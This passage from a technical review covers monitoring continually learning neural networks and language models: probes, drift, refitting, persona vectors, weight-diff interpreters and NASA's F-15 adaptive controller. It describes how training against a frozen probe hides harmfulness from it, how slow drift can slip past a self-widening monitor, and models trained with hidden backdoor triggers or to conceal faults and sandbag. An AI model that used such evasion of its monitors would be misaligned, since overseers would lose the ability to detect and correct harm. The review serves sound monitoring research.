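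The adaptive monitor did best on four of the five collections, but the measure doesn't account for new classes that the monitor missed. On the collection of letters and digits, the network learned at most 42 of the 47 classes with the adaptive monitor, but all 47 with each of the other three, including the random one. A monitor that raises fewer alarms also collects fewer labels. The test conditions were also favorable, because about half of the images at the start belonged to unknown classes. False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms where new classes are rare, a case that Lukina and colleagues leave to future work.

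They also retrained a copy of the network that assisted the monitor, and left the original in place. The copy was often less accurate than a network trained on all classes from the start (54% versus 79% on animals and vehicles).

### Probes on a language model in training

The classifiers learned in a few large steps, with time to rebuild the monitor after each one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tracked probes on three small language models as the models continued training. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes were close to chance in all three. This is a much larger drop than Duan found after single fine-tuning updates, so a probe's performance after one update to a finished model is a poor guide to how long it will keep working during continuous training.

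The models still encoded the information. Dingeto realigned the activations by fitting an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector) to about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations. The map restored the probes' full performance in all three models that had trained further and in all six transfers between separately trained models. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and a map that could also stretch and skew the activations in 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it.

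A single map therefore still fitted after 1,500 steps, but Dingeto concludes that anyone who uses probes on a model in training needs an explicit procedure for recalibrating them.

### Training a network to stay readable

Developers can train the network to suit the monitor instead of building new monitors as the network changes. In *Into the unknown*, an extended version of the active-monitoring paper, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) added the distance d to the training loss. This packs the activations of each class more closely, which leaves more room outside the boxes for unfamiliar inputs. To protect performance on the main task, they made the weight of the new term depend on the network's accuracy. With a minimum accuracy of 90%, the weight is 0.9 for a perfect network, 0.68 at 95% accuracy and zero at 90%.

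Every change to the network changed where the boxes should be, so Kueffner and colleagues recomputed them after each pass through the training data. They then held the boxes fixed for the second half of training because the network converged more easily that way. The retrained network learned 42 of the 43 traffic signs instead of 37, but the share of correct alarms stayed at 67%. On digits and clothing, that share rose by only one percentage point.

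Dingeto tried a similar idea on language models, using one interpreter model that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Dingeto trained the language model to bring its activations closer to the rebuilt versions. At every strength tested, this removed information that probes could previously read, and newly fitted probes couldn't recover it. The model predicted text as well as before, so checking its ordinary performance would not have revealed the loss.

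This happens because a rebuilt activation is an incomplete copy. Suppose the copy reproduces the small network's first middle activation but always gives 1.5 for the second. The network can remove the difference by making its second activation 1.5 for every input. The copy is then perfect, but the second activation no longer contains any information about the input, and no realignment can undo this erasure.

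Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, takes its targets from outside the network. During training, small linear classifiers read the activations and predict facts about the text, such as whether a particular word appeared in the last 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training also minimises the classifiers' errors, which pushes the network to keep those facts readable. Dingeto then used separate probes to measure how readable the facts were, in case the network and the classifiers had merely adapted to each other.

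In Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, the AUC of these separate probes was 0.97 to 0.99 for 64 chosen words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The model's prediction error rose by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero and roughly equivalent to having 1% more equally likely next words. For 512 chosen words, the error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, equivalent to 15% to 22% more equally likely next words.

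One version for 512 words failed even though its classifiers had low error. Most of the words are absent from any given passage, so the classifiers achieved this by always predicting "absent", and the separate probes found nothing readable. Giving the rare "present" cases more weight fixed the problem.

The benefit faded once the extra training stopped. When Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued to train the model, the AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps and to about 0.80 after 2,000, little better than in a model that had never had the classifiers. Applying the extra training at every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.85 to 0.90.

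RECAP didn't make other words more readable, so developers would have to choose in advance what to monitor. Altering the monitored activations barely changed the model's behaviour. A probe can therefore read a fact correctly even if the model makes little use of it. The evidence comes from very small models and mostly single training runs.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

In RECAP, the probes only measured the result of training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the probe that monitors a network also supplies the training signal. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used two chat models that complied with harmful requests. One was an 8-billion-weight Llama model whose refusals they had removed, and the other was a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with no moderation mechanism.

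The first probes were fitted on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, the probes scored its activations, and an adapter was updated to make the activations look harmless to them. A second loss term limited how much the model's answers to ordinary requests changed.

The team compared three ways of handling the probes:

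- Frozen probes stayed the same throughout.
- Continuously updated probes kept their weights and trained further on the current activations after every step of the model.
- Retrained probes started from scratch after every step of the model.

Each version used either a single linear probe or a group of 16 probes that could also form curved boundaries. The group classified a token as harmful if any of the 16 probes flagged it.

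Training a network against a fixed monitor can make the monitor uninformative. With frozen probes, the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the probes no longer detected a problem. Updating the probes reduced the score substantially, and retraining them had a similar effect. By the end, the updated and retrained probes had rotated by up to about 90 degrees.

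The team then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. The table gives the AUC of these probes at the best layer, measured on held-out labelled answers.

| Probes during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
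| Retrained from scratch | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The distinction between harmful and harmless answers remained in every case, even where the frozen probe had failed, so an operator could recover it by refitting the probe. However, some later layers became harder to read with retrained probes.

A similar experiment on honesty used a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The model's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated probe, and to as much as 0.75 with a group of 16. New probes still had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used for fitting.

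Less harmful answers were not always sensible. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests at the checkpoints chosen for evaluation, and often changed the subject or produced broken text instead. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. The experiment was also short, and the team leaves open whether the information would remain after stronger training.

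### How often to refit

The right interval between resets depends on how fast the scores move. In the example at the end of the previous section, each update raised every score by 0.1 standard deviations. At that rate, a false-positive rate of 1% rises to 1.7% after two updates and 2.1% after three. To keep it from doubling, an operator has to reset the threshold after every second update, or every ten hours at Cursor's pace. If each update moved the scores by only 0.01 standard deviations, the same threshold would last for 27 updates.

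After each training step of the model, the ETH and Tübingen team refitted its linear probe for 2,000 steps, or 500 for the group of 16. A linear probe is small enough to make this practical, but other monitors take longer to refit. On a laptop processor, Kueffner and colleagues took about 4 minutes to retrain their network on animals and vehicles, and 41 minutes to refit its monitor. Most of the 41 minutes went on one step that simplifies the activations. If a network kept learning during that time, the new monitor would be out of date by the time it was ready. To avoid this, the operator would have to pause learning, use a simpler monitor or make each update smaller.

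Refitting a monitor on a fixed schedule wastes effort when little has changed and comes too late after a sudden change. Active monitoring instead adapts the monitor when the share of correct alarms falls below 90%. But people label only the inputs that raised an alarm, so this share doesn't measure missed cases, and a monitor that misses almost all of them can still score 100% if its few alarms are correct.

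To find misses, people also have to check a random sample of the inputs that passed. If one in 1,000 of these is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful input, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Finding rare harmful inputs therefore takes large samples, even if the checkers never make a mistake.

### Where the labels come from

Active monitoring needs a lot of human work. The limit of 3,000 labels for handwritten digits was 5% of the collection. Labeling the same share of a million daily requests would take 50,000 labels a day. Lukina and colleagues also assume that someone can give the correct answer immediately, and they point out that in medical imaging there may be nobody who can.

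Reusing old labels takes much less work. The ETH and Tübingen team ran the same labelled answers through the model each time it changed and recorded the new activations. This works as long as the labels still describe the danger and only the network's way of encoding it has changed. It doesn't provide examples of a harmful method that the network has just learned.

Old labels may also cover only some forms of the danger. The honesty probes were trained on cases where the model had been instructed to deceive. New probes fitted to the original model had an AUC of 0.99 on instructed deception but only 0.73 on lies told under pressure. After the model was trained against the probes, the AUC on lies told under pressure was 0.69 to 0.72. Refitting more often would not close this gap, because the labels limited the probes from the start.

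A program can produce unlimited labels for some facts. Dingeto's targets came from the text, where a program can check whether a word occurred. Later events can also provide labels, as in Byrnes's Thought Assessors, but not for dishonesty that nobody discovers. Dingeto's affine map needs no labels, but it transfers only the distinction the old probe already made.

### When the monitor adapts to harm

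A monitor that treats recent behaviour as normal can come to accept harmful behaviour that develops slowly. Suppose the first neuron's activation normally lies between 0.30 and 0.52, as in the box above, and a value near 1.00 means the network is doing something dangerous. The monitor raises an alarm when the activation is more than 0.02 above the top of the box. Every night, it widens the box to include the activations from all the inputs it accepted that day.

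If the highest activation rises by 0.01 a day, the monitor accepts 0.53 on the first day and moves the top of the box there. It then accepts 0.54, and so on. After 48 days the activation reaches 1.00 without an alarm, although a jump from 0.52 to 1.00 would have raised one immediately. A fixed box would have raised an alarm on the third day, at 0.55, but it would also have done so if harmless learning had moved the activation by the same amount. The activations alone can't show whether the change is harmless.

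Active monitoring is less exposed to this because inputs that pass don't change the boxes, so a slow drift eventually crosses the threshold and a person sees it. But every correction of a false alarm raises the threshold, which all the neurons share. When a false alarm about the first neuron raised it from 1 to 1.14 in the example above, the accepted range for the second neuron also grew, from 0.03 to 0.034 on either side of the centre, though nobody had checked an input in that extra range. After many such corrections, the monitor could accept activations that a person would have rejected.

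A probe refitted on a fixed set of labels adapts to changes in the activations without changing what counts as harmful, because the labels determine that. This protection disappears if the operator keeps replacing the labels with new judgements and the people who make them get used to the network's behaviour. None of these experiments included a network that became harmful gradually, so there is no measurement of how often any of these monitors would miss such a change.

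Operators can reduce the risk by keeping some checks fixed. They can require every refitted monitor to detect a stored set of known harmful examples, or limit how far a box may grow before someone investigates. But the stored examples don't include new kinds of harm, and the growth limit will sometimes interrupt harmless learning.

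## Reading what an update changed in the network

Refitting keeps a monitor accurate for the dangers its builders chose to detect. If an update also teaches the network to recommend reckless investments, a probe for personal data may still work perfectly, and no one will be alerted. Several methods therefore compare the network before and after the update to find what it changed.

### Shifts along a named trait

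Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or flattery. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they find one by prompting a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracting one set of average activations from the other. They check that the direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. *Where is the Mind?* reports that adding such a direction makes a model misbehave and subtracting it suppresses the misbehaviour.

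Suppose the small network's two middle activations average 1.8 and 2.6 when it shows a trait, and 1.0 and 2.0 when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference, (0.8, 0.6), which has a length of 1. The learning step in the first section moved the activations for an input of 2 by 0.4 and 0.2, so the shift along this vector is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. An operator would average this figure over many prompts after each update and investigate if the average passed a limit. Even a small shift shows up in the average if the activations for most prompts move the same way.

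A vector for a general trait can detect an update even when the training data contain no mention of the trait. *Where is the Mind?* describes a model that was trained only to delete files by force and then gave malicious answers to four unrelated questions. Its explanation is that the training data were easier to fit by moving along an existing "evil" direction than by learning the narrow task alone.

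The direction itself seems to last through a lot of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from successive checkpoints (saved copies) of the open model OLMo-3. Vectors from early in its training still steered the finished chat model. But steering can work even when the vector is inaccurate. A vector that is 60 degrees off still has half its length along the right direction, so doubling its strength makes up for the error, while an alarm with a fixed limit can't compensate in this way.

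The measured size of a shift also depends on which network's activations are used. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a direction related to its usual assistant character. The shift was 0.06 standard deviations when measured with the original network's activations and 0.63 when measured with the fine-tuned network's own. The larger figure includes changes in how the weights encode the same text, so it can rise even when the answers have hardly changed.

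The name given to a trait direction can also mislead. In the same work, the direction for impoliteness separated contemptuous answers from others with an AUC of 0.98, but the direction for sycophancy barely separated answers that pushed back against the user from those that did not (0.57). For some traits, the usual extraction method fails to find a direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) took one such direction from a related fine-tuned model, but leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after further fine-tuning.

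### Directions in the weight change

An operator who doesn't know which trait to look for can take the directions from the update. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits the difference for each weight matrix into a sum,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input (v) and moves the layer's output in one direction (u) with strength σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The method keeps the few strongest directions and monitors the activations along them. In the small network's middle layer, the weights change by 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a single direction, (0.89, 0.45), with a strength of 0.22. An input of 2 moves the activations 0.45 along it.

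The strongest directions in an update may not be the informative ones. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) examined adapters that each contained a different document of instructions for a language model. The weight changes of two adapters had an average similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction, and only 11.6% of their total squared size was specific to one adapter. When the team translated the strongest directions into words, 40% of an adapter's top 40 words occurred in its own document. Subtracting the average of all the adapters raised this share to 73%. One program generated all of these adapters, so separately trained ones may have less in common.

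If every update to a network that keeps learning pushes it slightly in the same harmful direction, subtracting the average of past updates removes that push from what the monitor examines.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes how a network processes text that has nothing to do with the subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to work out what a model was trained on without seeing the training data:

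1. They run 10,000 ordinary texts through the old and the new network.
2. At the middle layer, they subtract the old activations from the new ones for the first five tokens of each text, and average the differences at each position.
3. They insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which words it predicts.
4. They steer the new network with the average difference while it answers 20 ordinary requests.
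5. A language model studies the results, may put a few questions to both networks, and describes what the training was about.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Steering it with the average difference made it put cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, which had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. A separate model, given the right answers, graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the description had the broad subject right. With activation differences and five questions, the investigating model scored at least 2 on 91% of the test models. Without the differences but with 50 questions, it did so on 39%. Detailed descriptions were harder, and only 30% earned at least a 4.

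The trace exists because all the training examples have something in common. If every example is about baking, the network can reduce its error by leaning towards baking all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant lean, the models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting other text.

The same explanation suggests when the method will fail. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the trace, and with equal numbers of each, no investigating model averaged more than 2. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no trace. Part of the difficulty is that averaging cancels changes in opposite directions. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces random variation by a factor of 100, so it can reveal a very small constant shift. But if an update raises an activation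 by 0.4 on half the texts and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, the average difference is zero.

A system like Cursor's learns from many users with different tasks, which is closer to broad training than to the narrow cases. The method is better suited to detecting other dangers, such as a batch of near-identical poisoned examples that dominates one update. The operator wouldn't need the immediately preceding version for comparison. When Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before their chat training, the narrow subject was still recognisable.

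### Features followed across checkpoints

An average difference describes an update as a whole. To find out which concepts appeared or disappeared, researchers first split the activations into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them. Many of these directions turn out to respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two or more checkpoints at once:

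old activations ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

new activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

The strengths f are the same in both lines, but each feature has separate directions in the old network (a) and the new one (b). If a feature's direction has length 0 in the old network and 1 in the new one, the feature appeared between the two checkpoints. If the directions have length 1 in both networks but point different ways, the feature has only drifted.

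*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied this to checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Detectors for particular tokens developed into detectors for whole grammatical groups, even after the model's accuracy stopped improving, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed these later changes. The method can date a change only to the interval between two checkpoints.

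The dictionary is also incomplete, so a monitor that relies on it will miss changes in the part it leaves out. When the researchers replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's prediction error mostly rose by less than 0.2 nats, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. People or another model must still label the features.

### Models that describe a weight change

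Interpreter models could describe what an update changed directly, without this labelling. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of the same model, each on generated answers that brought up a topic they had chosen. They then trained one extra adapter across the copies, so that any copy with the adapter attached would name its own topic when asked. They tested the adapter on 100 updated copies that were not used to train it.

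The updates were hard to detect from outside because each copy mentioned its topic only when a message began with a secret code. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. The copies' own answers scored 1.21 when they were asked directly, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

But each adapter worked only for the kind of update it had been trained on. An adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on updates containing news stories, and an adapter for news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret codes, but these adapters failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. An operator could therefore learn what a network would do without learning what would trigger that behavior.

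*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used more varied updates and a larger Llama model with 70 billion weights. It also added a training stage that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. The main test used 56 models that had hidden faults and had been trained not to disclose them. An auditing agent using the adapter included the right fault among its ten guesses in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

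The adapter's reports were less complete when a model had learned many things at once. One test model had 52 biases, which all served the aim of pleasing an automatic grader. The adapter reported 16 of the biases but never the aim. False reports were also common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance on tests in 33.0% of answers about two models that did this, but also in 15.8% of answers about models with other faults. If one update in 100 caused this behaviour, an answer reporting it would be right only about 2% of the time, so an operator has to compare rates over many answers.

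In continual learning, how well an adapter detects a fault can depend on whether the fault arose before or after the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues found that an adapter reported two faults in 22% and 26% of answers when the faults arose after its training, but in 8% and 10% when the network used for that training already had them. Repeatedly retraining the adapter on the latest version may therefore make older faults harder to detect. Keeping the original adapter avoids this, but the network gradually becomes less like the version the adapter was built for.

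### Side effects that nobody intended

In both experiments, the researchers had deliberately put the behaviour into the model. Ordinary updates more often weaken a safeguard by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested 213 public fine-tuned models on 1,523 requests in 13 categories of harm. A grading model scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. If a model's average score for cybercrime rose from 1.8 to 2.3, for example, the correct description would be that fine-tuning had made it riskier in that category.

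They trained an adapter to give these descriptions. It receives the output of the original weights and the update's contribution separately, whereas earlier versions received only the layer's ordinary input. It generally did better than the earlier design and worked to some extent on models and categories left out of its training. This is the most direct attempt to detect diffuse changes, but someone still has to ask about a category, and the design assumes that the update is a separate adapter, which Composer's updates are not.

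An interpreter's good score doesn't show which of its inputs it used. Swadha and colleagues trained several programs to write out the instructions an adapter contained, then tested which inputs the programs used by swapping in the wrong adapter. One program received the adapter's numbers in encoded form, along with keywords and similar instructions that the team had already looked up from the adapter. It recovered 22.7% of the key instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so it was relying on the accompanying text and took almost nothing from the encoded numbers. Programs that ran the adapter inside its network recovered 39% to 44% with the right adapter and only 1.3% to 1.5% with the wrong one.

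Those adapters were trained in a way that stored the text. When an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the instructions, the trained programs recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. Most networks that learn from experience are like this second kind of adapter, since no document describes what they have learned.

### Models that describe activations

An interpreter can also work from the activations of one input at a time. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to answer questions about another network's activations, which it takes as input. They trained it on about a million examples of tasks such as guessing the words before or after the text that produced the activations. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights and the equivalent of 90 hours for one with 70 billion. They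 then used the oracle on fine-tuned versions of the network without retraining the oracle.

In one test, models gave hints about a secret word they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. To study an update, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between the model's activations before and after the update on the same prompt. In one case, the oracle identified that the model had been trained on risky financial advice, even though the prompt was harmless.

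The oracle can't tell how large the difference is. Before inserting a vector v into its own activations h, it rescales v to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Small and large changes in the same direction therefore produce the same input, so the operator has to measure the size of the change separately. The answers are also hard to verify. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, without detecting anything the text didn't already reveal. Subtracting activations for the same prompt removes much of the text's contribution.

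The methods place different demands on an operator after each update:

| Method | Must someone name the concept first? | Small, diffuse changes | Work after each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Yes | Visible if most prompts shift the same way along the trait | Run a fixed set of prompts |
| *Watch the Weights* | No | Missed unless they are among the strongest directions | Split up each weight difference |
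| Activation differences | No | Little or no trace after broad training | Run 10,000 text openings through both versions, then investigate |
| Crosscoders | No, but the features need labels afterwards | Can be missed if the dictionary leaves them out | Train a new crosscoder |
| Interpreters of weight changes | No, but training must cover similar changes | Yoshida and colleagues trained for them, using named categories | Ask many questions |
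| Activation Oracles | No, but someone must ask a suitable question | Uncertain, and the size of the change is lost | Run prompts and ask questions |

Larger interpreters also tend to work better. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on Qwen models, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. These interpreters are as big as the networks they describe, whereas a linear probe needs only one weight per activation.

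### Behaviour can change long before representations

An update can stop a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long that knowledge lasts. They trained networks on an artificial language in which each symbol could be written in six interchangeable ways, then continued training on text that used only three of the six.

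The networks soon stopped producing the other three forms. But when those forms appeared in the input, the networks still processed them almost exactly like the permitted ones and used them to predict what came next. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

The behaviour and the knowledge disappear for different reasons. The training data push steadily against the unused forms, which removes the behaviour. If each step moves a weight by η, the learning rate, then t steps in the same direction move it by ηt. The data neither protect nor damage the knowledge of those forms, so random steps in all directions erode it. Random steps move a weight by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is thus proportional to 1/η for the steady push and 1/η² for the random steps. Tripling the learning rate should make the behaviour disappear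 in a third of the steps and the knowledge in a ninth. Results at three learning rates fitted both predictions.

Luo and colleagues then changed the training so that forms the network had already suppressed no longer affected it. The knowledge faded as fast as before, which supports the explanation. A penalty for moving away from the original weights could preserve the knowledge.

A similar delay occurred with natural language. When a model trained on English and French was trained further on English alone, its French output stopped well before step 100, but its ability to represent French declined only after step 100. Until that step, the model recovered its French immediately when French text returned. In two larger programming models, the delay appeared only in some cases. All of these experiments used supervised examples, so they don't establish how learning by trial and error behaves.

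Because of the delay, good behaviour after an update gives a monitor only weak evidence that a dangerous ability is gone. A probe can still detect the ability in the activations, and a later update could quickly bring the behaviour back. A network that keeps learning may eventually reach the slower stage too, in which refitting the probe no longer makes it work.

Dingeto measured drift by applying an old probe to a new version of the network, and found that probes were close to chance within 1,500 training steps. Luo and colleagues compared different inputs within the same version, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Dingeto's.

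### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

Knowing what an update changed doesn't tell an operator how often the change will cause serious harm. Rare failures take very large samples to find, just as rare harmful inputs do: about three million tests if the network fails on one input in a million. ARC hopes to calculate such probabilities from the weights instead. One of its researchers sets out the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*:

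1. Watch the training and record each piece of structure as learning adds it to the network.
2. Turn these records into advice for a program that estimates the network's behaviour from its weights.
3. Combine the program with a description of the likely inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

A ReLU neuron's average activation can be estimated without test inputs. Suppose the sums it receives follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron turns negative sums into zero, so its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. An ARC algorithm carries such calculations through a network layer by layer. For simple networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs, it estimates the average output more efficiently than random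 testing.

This result holds on average over random weights, but trained weights aren't random. A trained network's behaviour can lie many standard deviations from the estimate, and ARC's working assumption is that some structure must then explain the gap. The second step would supply that structure, but according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of it. ARC has also spent very little time on realistic inputs or on precisely defining the behaviour it wants. An optional part of the plan would detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical claim.

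ARC's reason for watching the whole of training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm that well, inspecting the finished network wouldn't help, but someone who had watched the algorithm form might still know what it does. ARC's method would therefore need records from the start of training, which a company that builds on another developer's finished model usually doesn't have.

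## NASA's F-15 flight tests of a network that learned in the air

A network with only a few weights is much easier to interpret. NASA flew one on a modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, and it kept learning during the flight. It was meant to keep the aircraft controllable after damage, such as the loss of part of a wing surface, because engineers can't prepare a controller for every kind of damage in advance. Researchers designed several monitors for the project, but only the simplest were used in flight.

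### Two designs

The first design learned how a damaged aircraft differed from a healthy one. A pre-trained network supplied the expected values of the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, numbers that describe how strongly the aircraft responds to, say, a movement of its tail. Another program estimated the same numbers in flight from sensor readings. A Dynamic Cell Structure network learned the differences between the expected and estimated values. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues explain in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* that these differences grow when a control surface breaks or a sensor fails.

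A Dynamic Cell Structure network represents its data with a set of connected points. As it learns, it moves the points and adds new ones until their arrangement resembles that of the data.

The second design skipped the estimates and learned directly from the aircraft's errors. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, sets the two designs side by side. In the second, a reference model describes how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. A controller with fixed settings calculates how to move the control surfaces, and the network adds a correction when the aircraft doesn't respond as the reference model prescribes. For pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, the correction is a weighted sum of seven inputs:

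U = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₇b₇.

The inputs include the pitch command, the current error, the accumulated error and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Eighty times a second, the network adjusts each weight at the rate

dw/dt = −G(e·b + L·|e|·w),

where e is the error signal, b is the weight's input and G sets the speed of learning. The first term reduces the error, much like the learning step in the first section. The second pulls the weight back towards zero. With an input of 1 and L = 0.5, the two terms cancel once the weight reaches a size of 2, so a persistent error can't push it any further.

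All the flight results below come from the second design. Most of the research on monitors used the first.

### A boundary around normal flight

Engineers can record as much normal flight as they like, but they can't record every possible failure. Liu and colleagues therefore used Support Vector Data Description, a method that learns a boundary from normal examples alone. It looks for the smallest sphere that contains all of them. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, the method minimises R² while keeping

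‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R²

for every normal example xᵢ. The centre turns out to be a weighted average of the examples, a = Σαᵢxᵢ, in which the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Most of them are zero. Only examples on the boundary count, so the monitor doesn't have to store the rest.

A plain sphere fits most real data badly. The method therefore replaces ordinary distances with a measure of similarity,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²),

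which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. A new observation z counts as normal if

1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²,

where the last sum runs over all pairs. The boundary can now curve around the data.

Suppose the only two normal examples are at 0 and 1 on a line, and s is 1. By symmetry, each has a weight of 0.5, and the formula gives R² = 0.32. An observation at 0.5 passes because its score of 0.13 is below R², while one at 1.2 scores 0.49 and raises an alarm. A larger s would make the monitor less sensitive to such small distances, and engineers can also accept scores somewhat above R². Both s and the alarm threshold need testing, because normal examples alone don't show how far outside the boundary a real failure would lie.

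Each frame of data from the F-15 simulator contained four sensor readings and three differences between expected and estimated derivatives. Liu and colleagues fitted the boundary to 800 frames from 40 seconds of normal flight. They simulated two failures, each at frame 100 of a ten-second run. In one, the left stabilator, a movable horizontal tail surface, stuck at +3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron, a hinged surface that rolls the aircraft, lost half its area.

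The monitor's novelty scores peaked after frame 100 in both runs. The frames with the damaged aileron lay further outside the boundary, as expected for the more serious failure. However, both failures were sudden, and 40 seconds of flight cover few of the manoeuvres a pilot might make. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how often the monitor would raise a false alarm during an unusual but healthy flight.

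Brief disturbances are one source of false alarms. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) use the duration and size of a disturbance to distinguish a brief run of unusual data from a lasting failure. This delays detection somewhat, because a failure looks like a passing disturbance at first.

Computing time was another obstacle, because the number of steps in the standard calculation grows with n³ for n examples. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) divided the data into parts and combined the results, which reduced the growth to n^(3/2) log n. For 800 examples, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 200,000 steps instead of 500 million.

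### Checking whether learning settles

An alarm from the boundary doesn't mean that the network is failing, because coping with damage is its job. Liu and colleagues used a separate monitor to check whether it was succeeding. This monitor rests on a method by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov for proving that a system is stable. The method requires a function V of the system's state x that measures how far the system is from its solution, here placed at x = 0:

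- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else;
- V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) ≤ 0, so V never increases from one step to the next.

A system with such a function stays near the solution if it starts nearby. If V falls at every step, the system also approaches the solution.

The same learning rule can be stable or unstable depending on the data. A simple example is a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input b. If the right weight is w*, a gradient-descent step with learning rate η multiplies the difference w* − w by 1 − ηb². With η = 0.1 and an input of 2, each step shrinks the difference to 0.6 of its size and its square, V, to 0.36, so learning settles. With an input of 5, the difference changes sign and grows to 1.5 times its size, so V rises to 2.25 times its old value.

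This dependence limits what engineers can prove before a flight. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, proved that learning converges within a bounded time when the training data stay the same. For data that change over time, the dissertation proposes calculating the stability of learning while the network is operating.

In operation, nobody knows the right weights, so the monitor can't calculate V as in the example. Liu and colleagues instead compared distances between the points in the Dynamic Cell Structure network with distances in the incoming data. They combined these comparisons into four functions that respond to different parts of the learning rule. An engineer can then look at four graphs instead of several dozen.

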